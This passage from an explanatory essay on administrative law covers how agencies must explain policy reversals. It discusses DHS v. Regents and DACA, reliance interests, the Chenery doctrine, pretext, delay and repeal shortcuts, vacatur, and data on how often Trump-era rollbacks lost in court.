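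Three federal trial courts ruled against the government. One of them, in Washington, gave DHS 90 days to issue a new memorandum that better explained why DACA was unlawful. Kirstjen Nielsen, who had succeeded Duke, responded in June 2018 with a memorandum that left Duke's decision in place and defended it on three grounds. According to the opinion on FindLaw, she repeated that DACA was illegal, added that DHS should avoid a policy of such doubtful legality in any case, and gave policy reasons, including a preference for leaving decisions about whole classes of immigrants to Congress. In her last paragraph she acknowledged the "asserted reliance interests" of DACA recipients and concluded that they did not outweigh her other reasons.

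### What Duke left out

Everyone in the case agreed that DHS could end DACA. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the department had not properly explained why it was ending the program. He judged the decision on Duke's memorandum alone because Nielsen had chosen to defend Duke's decision rather than make a new one. Nielsen's policy reasons did not appear in that memorandum.

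A statute requires DHS to follow the Attorney General's view of immigration law. Roberts therefore assumed, without deciding, that DACA was illegal, as Sessions had concluded. He then asked what Duke could still decide, and found that she had overlooked two matters.

One was whether to keep forbearance without the benefits. The Fifth Circuit had objected to the benefits and said that its ruling did not require DHS to deport anyone or change its enforcement priorities. The 2012 memorandum was almost entirely about forbearance, and only one sentence dealt with work permits. Eligibility for Social Security and Medicare came from a separate regulation, which DHS could have amended while continuing to defer deportations. Duke herself summarized the Fifth Circuit's ruling as a decision about benefits, yet she treated it as a sufficient reason to end both parts of the program.

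Roberts considered this the same error NHTSA had made when it found fault with automatic seatbelts and abandoned airbags as well. DHS had written in 2012 that forbearance was "especially justified" for productive young people who knew no other home, and the legal objection to benefits did not contradict this. The government argued that DHS could reasonably see forbearance and benefits as linked. "Perhaps," Roberts answered, but a good reason for keeping them together did not show that DHS had considered separating them. He held that this omission alone made the decision unlawful.

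Duke had also ignored reliance. The government said she did not have to consider it, because the 2012 memorandum stated that it conferred no substantive rights and gave protection for only two years at a time. Roberts accepted that these warnings might weaken a reliance claim, but he knew of no authority that they automatically defeated it. DHS had to judge their effect itself before a court could review its judgment.

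The challengers pointed out that DACA recipients had enrolled in degree programs, started businesses, bought homes and had children. A group of 143 businesses estimated that employers would have to spend $6.3 billion to hire and train replacements. The challengers also predicted a loss of $215 billion in economic activity and $60 billion in federal tax revenue over ten years. Roberts did not test these figures. He called the concerns noteworthy but not necessarily decisive, and left DHS to weigh them.

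### The four dissenters

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, thought that DHS never had the power to create DACA and that this was reason enough to end it. In his view, no amount of reliance could justify continuing to act without legal authority. He also objected that the Court was asking more of DHS to end the program than anyone had asked of it to start the program. DHS had created DACA without public comment and without discussing reliance. Its lawyers had since told several courts that it could revoke deferred action at any time. Thomas predicted that agencies would be less willing to grant this kind of relief if they knew that undoing it could take years of litigation.

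That last objection deserves attention from people who want more safeguards, since an agency may also hesitate to adopt a precaution it would find hard to drop. But Roberts answered the argument from illegality well. Sessions had objected to the benefits, and his objection did not settle whether to keep forbearance or how quickly to end the program. Duke had let some people renew for two years, so DHS evidently did not think everything had to stop at once.

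Justice Kavanaugh would have accepted Nielsen's memorandum, which discussed both policy and reliance. He expected the ruling to cause only some delay, because DHS could reissue much the same reasons as a new decision. Justice Alito complained that the courts had kept DACA in place for a whole presidential term without holding that the government could not end it.

The delay mattered a great deal. In July 2020 Acting Secretary Chad Wolf stopped accepting new applicants and cut renewals to one year while he reconsidered the program. In November a federal judge ruled that Wolf had not been lawfully in office when he did so. President Biden took office two months later and kept DACA, and DHS wrote it into a regulation in 2022. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit found that regulation unlawful too, but it left forbearance in force by separating it from work permits, a distinction Duke had failed to consider.

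### Find the reliance, judge its weight, compare it with other aims

Roberts summarized the duty in three steps. DHS had to assess whether there were reliance interests, determine whether they were significant, and weigh any significant ones against competing policy concerns. He also gave examples of ways in which Duke might have softened the decision:

- She could have allowed renewals for longer, so that recipients had time to reorganize their lives.
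- She could have set later end dates for people in the middle of a fixed commitment, to let them graduate, complete their military service or finish a course of medical treatment.
- She could have told immigration officers to give weight to a person's reliance on DACA when they decided whether to deport that person.

DHS did not have to adopt any of these. It could have decided that the warnings in the 2012 memorandum made reliance unjustified, or that reliance on unlawful benefits deserved little or no weight. It could also have accepted that the reliance was serious and found that other aims outweighed it. The government would probably have had a good chance of winning under ordinary review with any of these answers, but it lost because Duke had given none.

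The Court has not provided a scale for judging how serious reliance is, but its cases suggest several factors. A claim is stronger when the policy has been in place longer. Dealers had organized pay around the Labor Department's position for 33 years, and DACA was five years old when Duke ended it. A clear warning that the policy may change weakens a claim. It also matters whether the government gave particular people something definite. DACA and the FDA's plans for policing e-cigarettes both involved enforcement discretion, yet in *Wages and White Lion* the Court held that a belief about how the FDA would use its discretion was not a serious reliance interest. The difference is probably that DHS had approved each DACA recipient individually and many held work permits, while the FDA had only announced its priorities.

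To see how an agency might apply the three steps, suppose it proposes to withdraw the imaginary ladder standard's requirement for a wider base, and two companies write in. A manufacturer has spent $12 million on new tooling. A roofing contractor has stopped sending a second worker to steady the ladder, because all its ladders now have the wider base. The agency might give the manufacturer's claim modest weight, since the company can still sell wide ladders. The contractor's claim is more worrying. If it later buys narrow ladders without noticing the difference, its crews may climb them alone. The agency could still withdraw the requirement because of its cost, but it should consider delaying the change by a year or requiring a warning label on narrow ladders. If it rejects both ideas, it should say why.

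### Does the protected public have reliance interests?

In that example the contractor is a customer whom the standard protects. Lawyers disagree about whether an agency must consider the reliance interests of such people, or only those of parties with more direct claims on the agency. The answer affects most withdrawals of safety rules, because the firms bound by the rules often want them withdrawn.

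Vester distinguishes three groups: regulated parties; regulatory beneficiaries, such as the passengers an airbag rule protects; and benefit recipients, who get something directly from the agency, such as a payment or a permit. His way of telling them apart comes from a 2024 Supreme Court decision on time limits for lawsuits. Regulated parties and benefit recipients can challenge how an agency treats them in their own cases, whereas regulatory beneficiaries can only challenge the policy as a whole. DACA recipients were both regulated parties and benefit recipients, because immigration law regulated them and DACA gave them benefits. Their families and employers were regulatory beneficiaries.

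For decades before *Regents*, the Supreme Court gave special protection only to the reliance of regulated parties, and mainly to their investments. In 2016, Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, explained that an agency that upsets settled expectations imposes significant costs on regulated parties and may treat them unfairly. Vester argues that Roberts went further in *Regents*. Besides the DACA recipients' own plans, Roberts mentioned the effects on their 200,000 American-citizen children, the schools where they studied and taught, and the employers who had trained them. According to Vester, this was the first time the Court had required an agency to acknowledge the reliance of regulatory beneficiaries. He welcomes the requirement because he thinks it will make agencies moderate damaging reversals without limiting their freedom to act too much.

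Several lower courts have ruled in favor of such people. In 2020 a federal court in California stopped the Trump administration from suspending a Department of Agriculture survey used to set minimum pay for many farm workers. Two years later a court in Texas ruled against the Biden administration in favor of a nurse practitioner who taught fertility awareness, after health officials dropped that instruction from the services insurers had to cover without charge. Vester also cites a 2023 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit reversed a labor board decision because unions had relied on stable law when they bargained with employers.

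Critics think the lower courts have gone too far. *Administrative Reliance* (Damon-Feng, 2024) warns that a vague doctrine lets partisan litigants, including states, veto changes in federal policy and lets judges take over decisions that belong to the executive branch. Texas's lawsuits against the Biden administration lend this some support. When DHS ended the policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico, which was only about two years old, the Fifth Circuit held that the agency's failure to address reliance on the policy was enough by itself to make the decision unlawful. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2022 on other grounds and did not settle the point.

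Damon-Feng would have courts apply a preliminary test before reviewing how an agency treated reliance. The test would give priority to people with concrete expectations based on a right, status or benefit that the agency had granted them. DACA recipients and licensed companies would easily qualify. The passengers in *State Farm* probably would not, because NHTSA had never granted them anything individually. Under this test, an agency that weakens a safety rule might have to consider the reliance of the firms it regulates but not that of the people the rule protects.

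Other critics have different concerns. Cristina Rodríguez, whom Vester quotes, thinks that demanding a rigorous explanation for every change of policy can frustrate what voters have chosen. Deacon, who would limit the alternatives that agencies must consider, sees *Regents* as a straightforward application of older law. Engelberg-Nolan (2026), in *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests*, agrees with Damon-Feng that the current doctrine is open to partisan manipulation, and notes that the Supreme Court has not made clear who can claim reliance or how much attention an agency must give those claims. But she would design the doctrine to protect people, above all those who have little influence on an agency before it acts. Many regulatory beneficiaries fit that description better than a trade association does.

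Vester's reading of *Regents* goes somewhat further than the opinion does. Roberts attributed the claims about families and employers to the challengers and called them noteworthy. But when he explained DHS's error, he mentioned only the hardship to DACA recipients, and all the softer options he suggested were for them. The Court did not say that DHS would have lost if it had considered the recipients and overlooked their employers. Still, nothing in the opinion excludes other people, and an agency that ignores them takes a risk.

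The dispute matters less when a rule goes through notice and comment. The agency must answer significant comments whether or not a court would treat the commenter's interest as reliance. It must also consider the harm the rule was meant to prevent, because that harm is an important aspect of the problem. For example, an agency that repeals a crash standard has to discuss the extra injuries even if no passenger relied on the standard.

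A claim of reliance adds something to an estimate of a rule's benefits when people have acted because of the rule and would be worse off losing it now than if it had never existed. A hospital may have stopped testing a device itself because the manufacturer had to test it, or a state may have decided not to pass its own law. The estimate usually compares a world with the rule to a world without it, so it could easily miss the precautions that people gave up because of the rule. This seems a good reason to consider reliance by the public the rule protects, provided that they can point to something they did or stopped doing because of it. A general wish to stay safe supports having the rule but doesn't show that anyone relied on it.

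### Companies that want a rule to stay

Regulated firms do not always welcome the repeal of a rule. Many rules require them to buy equipment or change their processes years before the benefits appear. Bridgens argues in *Demystifying Reliance Interests in Judicial Review of Regulatory Change* that if an agency then repeals the rule, society may have paid for the investment without getting the benefits. On this view, deregulation can be as wasteful as regulation, especially when each new administration reverses the last one's rules.

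Bridgens wants the Supreme Court to define reliance interests more clearly and agencies to include them in their cost-benefit analyses. He also advises companies to put evidence of their reliance into the record while the agency is still deciding. Dealers could have drawn much the same lesson from Ginsburg's opinion in *Encino*.

Money already spent is not in itself a reason to keep a rule, because keeping the rule will not recover it. A company has a better claim if the value of its investment depends on the rule continuing. For example, a firm that has installed expensive filters may lose business to a competitor that put off buying them and can now charge less. A supplier that built a factory to make those filters may lose most of its customers, even though the rule never applied to it. In other cases, such as *State Farm*, the regulated firms have spent heavily on compliance and still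 want the rule rescinded.

Companies can also come to rely on the withdrawal of a rule, as carmakers may now that the EPA has repealed its greenhouse gas standards. An agency that later wants to restore a safeguard may have to consider what companies did while the safeguard was gone.

### Clean energy in 2026

Federal judges ruled in 2026 on two abrupt policy changes that affected wind and solar developers who had already committed money. The June ruling, against the IRS, was about when a project counts as under construction. Groom (2026), in *US judge scraps Trump policy restricting wind, solar tax breaks*, reports that wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 4, 2026, or start operating by the end of 2027, to qualify for a 30% tax credit.

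Since 2013, solar developers had been able to meet the construction test either by starting physical work or by spending at least 5% of the project's total cost, for instance on equipment, according to The National Law Review's *The 5% Safe Harbor May Be Back, But Questions Remain* (2026). The second method, known as the 5% safe harbor, let a developer secure the credit before breaking ground. In 2025 the IRS abolished it for wind and most solar projects. Federal Tax Procedure's *D.C. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Limiting Test for Clean Energy Credit* (2026) traces the decision to an executive order in which President Trump called for an end to subsidies for "unreliable" energy sources.

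In *Oregon Environmental Council v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who sits on the federal trial court in Washington, vacated the notice because the IRS had neither explained the change properly nor adequately addressed taxpayers' reliance, according to EY's *District court vacates IRS notice eliminating 5% safe harbor* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) add that the IRS had also failed to respond to alternatives proposed to it. The failures on reliance and alternatives are close to the two omissions in *Regents*. Bloomberg Tax's *Agency Policy Reversals Need Clear Explanation* (2026) points out that taxpayers had already arranged projects, financing and contracts around the old guidance. The president's order may explain why the IRS acted when it did, but the agency still had to give adequate reasons of its own.

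Under this ruling, an environmental group with standing may be able to overturn a change because the agency ignored an industry's reliance. The plaintiffs were environmental organizations, a tribal corporation, a consulting firm and a city, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Eliminating Five Percent Safe Harbor* (2026). Kollar-Kotelly dismissed two plaintiffs, the Hopi Utilities Corporation and the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents utility customers, and ruled for the others. She also applied the duty to guidance, although the Supreme Court had left open in *Wages and White Lion* whether the change-in-position doctrine covers guidance.

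Kollar-Kotelly ruled in the developers' favor on June 6, only four weeks before the deadline for starting construction. Holland & Knight cautioned that the safe harbor was available only until the IRS issued revised guidance or a higher court overturned the decision. A developer who wanted to use it in those four weeks had to commit 5% of a project's cost without knowing whether the ruling would last.

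Offshore wind companies got relief much faster. On December 22, 2025, the Interior Department, citing national security, paused offshore projects for which it had already granted leases, including some under construction. Mandelbaum's *As the Wind Turbine Turns* records that three developers won preliminary injunctions within four weeks. Judges in Washington ruled for Revolution Wind on January 12, 2026, and for Empire Wind on January 15. A judge in Virginia ruled for Virginia Electric and Power Company on January 16.

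To get a preliminary injunction before a court finally decides whether an agency acted lawfully, a company generally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm the court could not repair later. A half-built wind farm can help the company show both. The agency should have considered the money already spent before it stopped the work, and a long interruption may do damage that the company cannot recover from the government. When an agency suspends a safety rule, the people the rule protects may find it harder to get an injunction, because they often cannot say in advance which of them will be hurt.

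## Give the reasons at the time, and what happens if they fail

An agency has to put its reasons in the decision itself. If someone sues, the court will judge the withdrawal on those reasons alone, and neither the agency's lawyers nor its next leader can defend it with better ones. An agency that loses can usually try again, but it has to do so in the right way. Some agencies try to avoid the problem by delaying a rule, ignoring it or repealing it without public comment.

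### The Chenery doctrine

The *Chenery* doctrine takes its name from a dispute over shares in a utility holding company, the Federal Water Service Corporation, which needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. While the SEC was considering its plans, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. They committed no fraud and openly admitted they wanted to protect their position. The SEC refused to let them convert the shares because it believed courts had long forbidden this kind of trading by people in their role.

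In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The SEC might have justified the same order as a safeguard under the statute it administered, but it had not, and the Court would not supply that justification for it.

The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result for a different reason. It explained, based on its experience with reorganizations, that managers who control a company's accounts and the timing of its plans could be tempted to encourage other shareholders to sell cheaply. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order. Justice Murphy wrote that when Congress has left a judgment to an agency, a court that supplies a better reason is making that judgment itself. He also required the agency to state its reason clearly enough that judges do not have to guess what it is.

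Under the two rulings, an agency that loses in court can often try again. If the agency in the ladder example withdrew the standard only because of its cost, it could not defend the withdrawal in court by arguing that the wider base never prevented falls. But it could make that argument in a new decision if it had the evidence.

### Explain again or decide again

In *Regents*, the Supreme Court said an agency has two options when a court sends a decision back. It can explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or it can make a new decision for any reasons it likes, provided it follows the required procedures. For most rules, that means another round of notice and comment. Secretary Nielsen had chosen the first option for DACA, so the Court disregarded the policy reasons she added.

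Justice Kavanaugh objected that the doctrine restrains lawyers in court, not agency officials. Chief Justice Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker." He thought requiring a new decision makes officials accountable, because the public can respond to the real reasons in time. He also thought it reassures people that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and spares courts from reviewing a case that keeps changing.

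Kavanaugh's objection has some merit when an agency acts by memorandum, because a new decision may differ from a new explanation only in its wording. But an official who signs a new decision has to take responsibility for it and consider what has happened since the old one.

The next administration chose to decide again. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules That Migrant Protection Protocols Rescission Was Not Unlawful* (2022) describes how DHS ended a policy that made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico. The government had sent back more than 68,000 people under the policy before Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas ended it by memorandum in June 2021. Texas and Missouri sued, and a district judge found that Mayorkas had ignored some of the policy's benefits and ordered DHS to resume it.

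In October 2021, while the government's appeal was pending, Mayorkas issued a second memorandum that replaced the first, with a separate explanation of the points he had missed. He conceded that the policy had probably reduced migration but concluded that the harm to people waiting in Mexico outweighed this. The new termination would take effect only once a court had lifted the judge's order.

The Fifth Circuit held that DHS had made its decision in June and that the October memorandum merely continued it. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts called the memorandum "a new rescission" with its own reasons, and he did not think it mattered that DHS had wanted to end the policy from the start. Justice Alito objected that the memorandum could not be final because it had no legal effect while the judge's order bound DHS.

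The Court left the district court to decide whether the October reasons were good enough. Mayorkas still did better than Nielsen, because a court would at least consider his new reasons. An official in the same position should state that the new document replaces the old decision and answer each fault the court found.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

An agency can also lose if it gives a reason at the right time but did not act for that reason. This happened in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court case about adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross wrote in March 2018 that the Department of Justice had asked for the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Five justices found his decision reasonable on the evidence. But a different majority of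 five, which also included Chief Justice Roberts, sent it back to the agency because Ross's explanation did not match how he had made the decision.

After the challengers sued, the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. Those documents and other evidence showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached DHS and the immigration courts' office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce officials then helped write the Justice Department's request, and the Justice Department declined to meet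 the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Roberts concluded that the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived". He wrote that agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that this is pointless if the reasons are not genuine. The 2020 census did not include the question.

The ruling is narrow. Roberts accepted that officials may take office with firm preferences, look for support from other agencies and have political motives they do not mention. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had others, and the court may normally look beyond the agency's record only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". But Ross had given just one reason, and the evidence suggested that it had played no real part in his decision.

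Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any controversial policy would now allege pretext and demand internal documents. Such searches would be a serious burden if courts ordered them routinely, but the majority said they should be rare. An agency can reduce the risk of a pretext challenge by stating its main reason, even when that reason is politically awkward. If officials are withdrawing a safety rule because the industry finds it too expensive, they should say so and defend the choice on cost, provided the statute lets them consider it.

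### Delay, suspension and non-enforcement

An agency that does not want to defend withdrawing a rule may try to postpone it instead, for some of the same effect. It can do this with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. In July 2025 the EPA used one to postpone deadlines for cutting methane and other pollution from existing oil and gas sites. It said advance comment was unnecessary because the changes were small. Environmental groups replied that the effects on health were not small and that an approaching deadline is not an emergency.

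The courts never decided who was right. In December the EPA answered the comments and issued a final rule, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the lawsuit over the interim rule as moot, according to Hart-Curran and Kranz. In July 2026 the same court dismissed a similar challenge concerning iron and steel plants. It reasoned that even if the EPA had been wrong to skip advance comment, the court could offer no meaningful relief because the agency had since taken comments and issued a final rule.

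That reasoning makes sense for a single case, since canceling a rule the agency has already replaced would achieve little. But it allows an agency to suspend a safeguard for about five months without ever having to justify how it did so. Opponents can still challenge the final rule, as they have over oil and gas, but companies will not have had to meet the original deadlines in the meantime.

The delays to emission standards for coke ovens, which make fuel for steel mills, were poorly reasoned. In July 2025 the EPA postponed the standards because it considered the deadlines infeasible. It later withdrew the postponement, saying it did not believe the companies faced significant immediate difficulty. In November President Trump exempted all the ovens for two years, saying the technology was unproven. He used a Clean Air Act provision that no earlier president had used. Environmental groups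 have sued, and the government argues that courts have essentially no power to review the president's finding.

Suspending a rule is sometimes lawful, as the Court noted in *State Farm*, but an agency must still give reasons for doing so. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts vacated a freeze on federal approvals for wind energy projects. The agencies had justified the freeze by saying the president had ordered it. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that the court found this insufficient and faulted the agencies for ignoring other options and people's reliance on the existing policy. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* notes that the court also rejected the idea that calling the decision a "pause" put it beyond review.

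An agency that keeps a rule but stops enforcing it is harder to challenge than one that rescinds it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against states that used certain drugs for lethal injections. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such refusals. An agency has to choose how to use its resources, much as a prosecutor does, and when it does nothing, a court has no action to examine.

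The government argued in *Regents* that the same principle should bar courts from reviewing a general non-enforcement policy or its withdrawal. The Court did not decide this, because DACA also gave individuals formal approval. An agency that quietly stopped inspecting ladders would have a much stronger argument against review than DHS had.

Non-enforcement leaves companies at risk because the rule remains law and a later administration can start enforcing it. A company that ignored the rule would have little claim to reliance, as the e-cigarette makers found.

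### Repeal without public comment

Courts have treated the good-cause exception to notice and comment mainly as an emergency procedure. A 1947 Justice Department manual gives the example of an air accident investigation that reveals an urgent need for a new safety rule. Agencies also use the exception when they have no choice to make, for instance when a court has struck down the whole rule or Congress has vetoed it.

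President Trump tried to extend this second use in April 2025. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* listed ten Supreme Court decisions and told agencies to prioritize repealing rules that conflicted with them. Trump argued in it that keeping a plainly unlawful rule is against the public interest, and that public comment is unnecessary when the law requires repeal. Agencies had to send the White House a one-page explanation for each rule they had identified as possibly unlawful but decided to keep.

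The weak point in this argument is that someone first has to decide whether the rule is unlawful. If a court has already struck it down, the agency is only carrying out that ruling. If the agency is applying a decision about some other rule, it is making a legal judgment that may be wrong, and comments could show why. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that *Loper Bright*, the first decision on the president's list, governs how courts read statutes and leaves in place earlier rulings that upheld particular rules. Even if the agency is right about the law, it may be able to repair the rule or repeal only part of it. The D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that an agency needs notice and comment even to rescind a rule it issued defectively. Hart-Curran and Kranz acknowledge that *Centro* may have weakened the case for requiring notice and comment where a statute leaves an agency no discretion.

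The president's list also includes *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which Roberts quoted in *Regents* for the rule that courts judge an agency only on the reasons it gave when it acted. An agency that hurries a repeal and explains it only briefly has few reasons to rely on when it defends the repeal later.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* found that repeal without comment was "the exception, not the rule" in the administration's first year. Many of the most significant repeals went through the usual procedure, and the EPA took comments before rescinding its endangerment finding. Agencies were also slow to obey a separate order to attach expiry dates to their energy-related rules. Only two of the eleven agencies covered had responded, and they chose mainly obsolete or little-used rules. The agencies' lawyers probably saw that a repeal without comment would give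 opponents an easy argument in court.

Some agencies have instead said that a presidential order required them to repeal a rule. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a limit on water flow from showerheads a week after the president ordered it to, and gave no other reason. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost every showerhead on the market already met the limit. A similar repeal in 2026, which opened a marine monument off New England to commercial fishing, is now being challenged in court. Courts that have ruled on this argument have held that an agency carrying out a presidential order must still meet the APA's ordinary requirements.

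Few agencies have relied on the April memorandum, so courts have had little opportunity to rule on its main argument. They still police other procedural shortcuts, including those taken by Democratic administrations. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for several states that objected to a Biden administration rule on gas stoves and other cooking appliances. The Department of Energy had issued it as a direct final rule, without advance notice or a chance to comment.

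### What a court can order

If a withdrawal fails in court, the judge has to decide what should happen while the agency works on a new one. The usual remedy is vacatur. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that vacatur removes the legal effect of the agency's decision, whereas an injunction orders particular people to do or stop doing something. A challenger who proves that the decision was unlawful can ordinarily get vacatur. To get a permanent injunction, the challenger must also show that other remedies would not repair the harm and that the order would serve the public interest.

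Lower courts sometimes remand a decision without vacating it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this practice, and some lawyers think the words "shall set aside" in the APA forbid it. Under the D.C. Circuit's usual test, from *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a court considers how serious the agency's error was and how much disruption vacatur would cause. The choice determines which rule applies in the meantime:

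| What the court orders | Effect on the withdrawal | What applies while the agency reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Vacatur and remand | It loses its legal effect. | Ordinarily, the old rule |
| Remand without vacatur | It stays in force despite the error. | Whatever the agency put in place of the old rule, if anything |
| Vacatur after a set period | It stays in force until the period ends. | The old rule returns unless the agency fixes the problem in time. |

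The judge in Washington who gave DHS 90 days to explain the end of DACA used the last of these. Delay can help either side. If a safety rule has been gone for two years, manufacturers may have closed production lines, and a court may hesitate to restore the rule immediately. Challengers should therefore ask early for a stay, which suspends the withdrawal during the case, and collect evidence of the injuries that would occur without the rule.

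### Whether the ruling protects everyone

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case, unless the parties cannot get complete relief any other way. The Court expressly left open whether the APA allows a court to vacate an agency's decision for everyone.

The Justice Department says it does not, because it reads "set aside" to mean only that a court disregards the rule when deciding the case at hand. When the department made this argument in 2022, Roberts called it "fairly radical" and said that judges on the D.C. Circuit, where he used to sit, vacated rules "five times before breakfast". Gorsuch was more sympathetic. The reasoning in *CASA* also helps the department, because the Court relied on the traditional idea that judges give relief only to the parties.

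Vacatur has so far survived *Trump v. CASA*. In the year after the ruling, several lower courts refused to extend it to vacatur. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 16 new cases with nationwide injunctions in that year, compared with 34 in the five months before the ruling.

Whether courts can vacate a whole rule matters more to the people regulation is meant to protect than to the parties it regulates. If a bank successfully challenges a rule on how much capital banks must hold, a court can tell the agency not to enforce the rule against that bank. But if fishermen complain that an agency has let factories discharge too much waste, a similar exemption would not help them, because the agency does not regulate them. Kavanaugh made this point in a 2024 opinion, warning that such people would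 have no real remedy if courts could not vacate a rule as a whole.

People who challenge the withdrawal of a safety rule are usually in the fishermen's position. A court cannot restore a crash standard for just one passenger, because that passenger may ride in anyone's car. If the Supreme Court limits vacatur to the parties, the passenger would have to argue that complete relief requires restoring the standard for every car.

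## How often reversals fail in court, and whether the duty is worth its cost

*Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) reviews studies from several decades and finds that federal agencies won about 70% of court challenges to their decisions. In 2010 David Zaring pooled eleven of those studies with his own data and found a rate of 69%. The first Trump administration won much less often, especially when it loosened rules. Its losses are the best evidence of how often reversals fail, but it takes some work to tell whether the agencies were careless or the courts too demanding.

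### The first Trump administration

Three counts of its cases, from Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*, Taylor (2020) and Davis Noll, all show heavy losses:

| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Government wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | October 2018 | Challenges to rollbacks | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Taylor | December 2020 | Challenges to regulatory changes of all kinds | 28 of 165 (17%) |
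| Davis Noll | January 2021 | Court outcomes for regulatory changes of all kinds | 65 of 278 (23%) |
| Davis Noll, rollbacks only | January 2021 | Court outcomes for changes that reduced requirements | 13 of 79 (16%) |

The three are not fully independent, because they all draw on a list of cases that the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University published while Davis Noll worked there. The totals differ partly because she counted each court's ruling separately when several courts reviewed the same rule, while the institute combined them.

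Davis Noll compiled a list of cases from the trade press and press releases, checked it against other lists, and searched a legal database for cases she had missed. She wanted to know how well a president could make policy through agencies, so she left out routine disputes such as individual immigration decisions and arguments over contracts. She also left out suits that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had obeyed the law. The government did especially badly when it had merely postponed a rule, winning 6% of those cases.

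### What pushes the figures up or down

Opponents choose which rollbacks to challenge, and because lawsuits are expensive, they probably picked the weakest rules. When Brookings made its count, the administration had taken at least 143 significant deregulatory actions, and only 19 challenges had reached a result. Davis Noll's figures therefore don't show that five out of six rollbacks were unlawful. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts* (Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto) partly avoids this problem by starting from all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued between 1996 and the end of the first Trump administration, most of which never ended up in court.

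Selection cannot explain the whole gap, since the earlier studies also covered only challenged decisions. But those studies included many ordinary decisions, while Davis Noll concentrated on policies that advanced the president's agenda. A comparison between administrations is fairer. George Mason University's *Trump v THE LAW*, a critical opinion piece, gives the government an outright win rate of 31% under Trump and 55% under George W. Bush. With partial wins included, the rate was 43% under Trump and 77% under Clinton, Bush and Obama together. Both gaps are still large, though smaller than the one between 23% and 70%.

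Davis Noll counts withdrawn policies as losses, which lowers the government's win rate only slightly, from 26% to 23%. In 9% of the cases, the agency gave up its policy after someone sued. In 2017, for example, the Department of Energy abandoned a delay to efficiency standards for ceiling fans. Earlier studies could not include such cases because they relied on published rulings. The lawsuit may not always have been the reason for the withdrawal. When the EPA ended a policy of relaxed enforcement during the Covid-19 pandemic, its general counsel said the decision "had nothing to do with" the court case.

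Later appeals could matter more. By March 2021, agencies had appealed 38% of their losses and won a reversal in only 12% of those appeals, but almost half were still pending, and the Biden administration had little interest in pursuing them. The losses counted include the D.C. Circuit's January 2021 ruling against the repeal of the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power plants. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2022, too late for Davis Noll to include.

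In the cases in her study that courts decided, agencies lost 117 times because they had violated a statute or lacked authority, 78 times because they had not explained themselves adequately, and 26 times because they had wrongly skipped notice and comment. Some lost on several grounds. A poor explanation contributed to about 42% of the losses, so most of the failed policies would have failed even with a better explanation.

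In a little over a quarter of the cases that agencies lost because of inadequate explanations, the agency had mishandled costs and benefits. A federal court in California faulted the Bureau of Land Management for postponing compliance dates after considering what companies would save but not what the public would lose. This problem is hard to avoid when the original rule's analysis was favorable. The Obama administration had estimated that its limits on smoke from wood heaters would bring net benefits of $3 billion to $7 billion. An agency that wants to loosen such limits has to say how many more people will develop asthma or die early, or show that the first estimate was wrong.

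### Careless agencies or hostile judges

The administration's supporters blamed liberal judges for its losses. Davis Noll sorted the rulings by the party of the president who appointed the judge or, for panels, most of the judges. The government won 45% of its cases before Republican appointees and 16% before Democratic appointees.

In earlier studies, agencies usually won roughly 70% to 80% of cases before judges from the president's own party. Republican appointees rejected more than half of this administration's policies with no obvious political reason to do so, which suggests that many of the policies were legally weak. Inexperience early in the term does not explain the losses well either, because the overall win rate was 25% in the spring of 2019 and 23% at the end of the term, and agencies kept making the same kinds of mistakes.

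Still, the gap between the two groups of judges is wide, and Democratic appointees decided about 63% of the cases. If each group had decided half the cases and ruled for the government at the same rate as before, the government would have won around 30%. That is still a poor record, but it shows how much the result depended on which judges heard the cases. The two groups may have heard different kinds of cases, so politics may not explain the whole gap.

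### The second term

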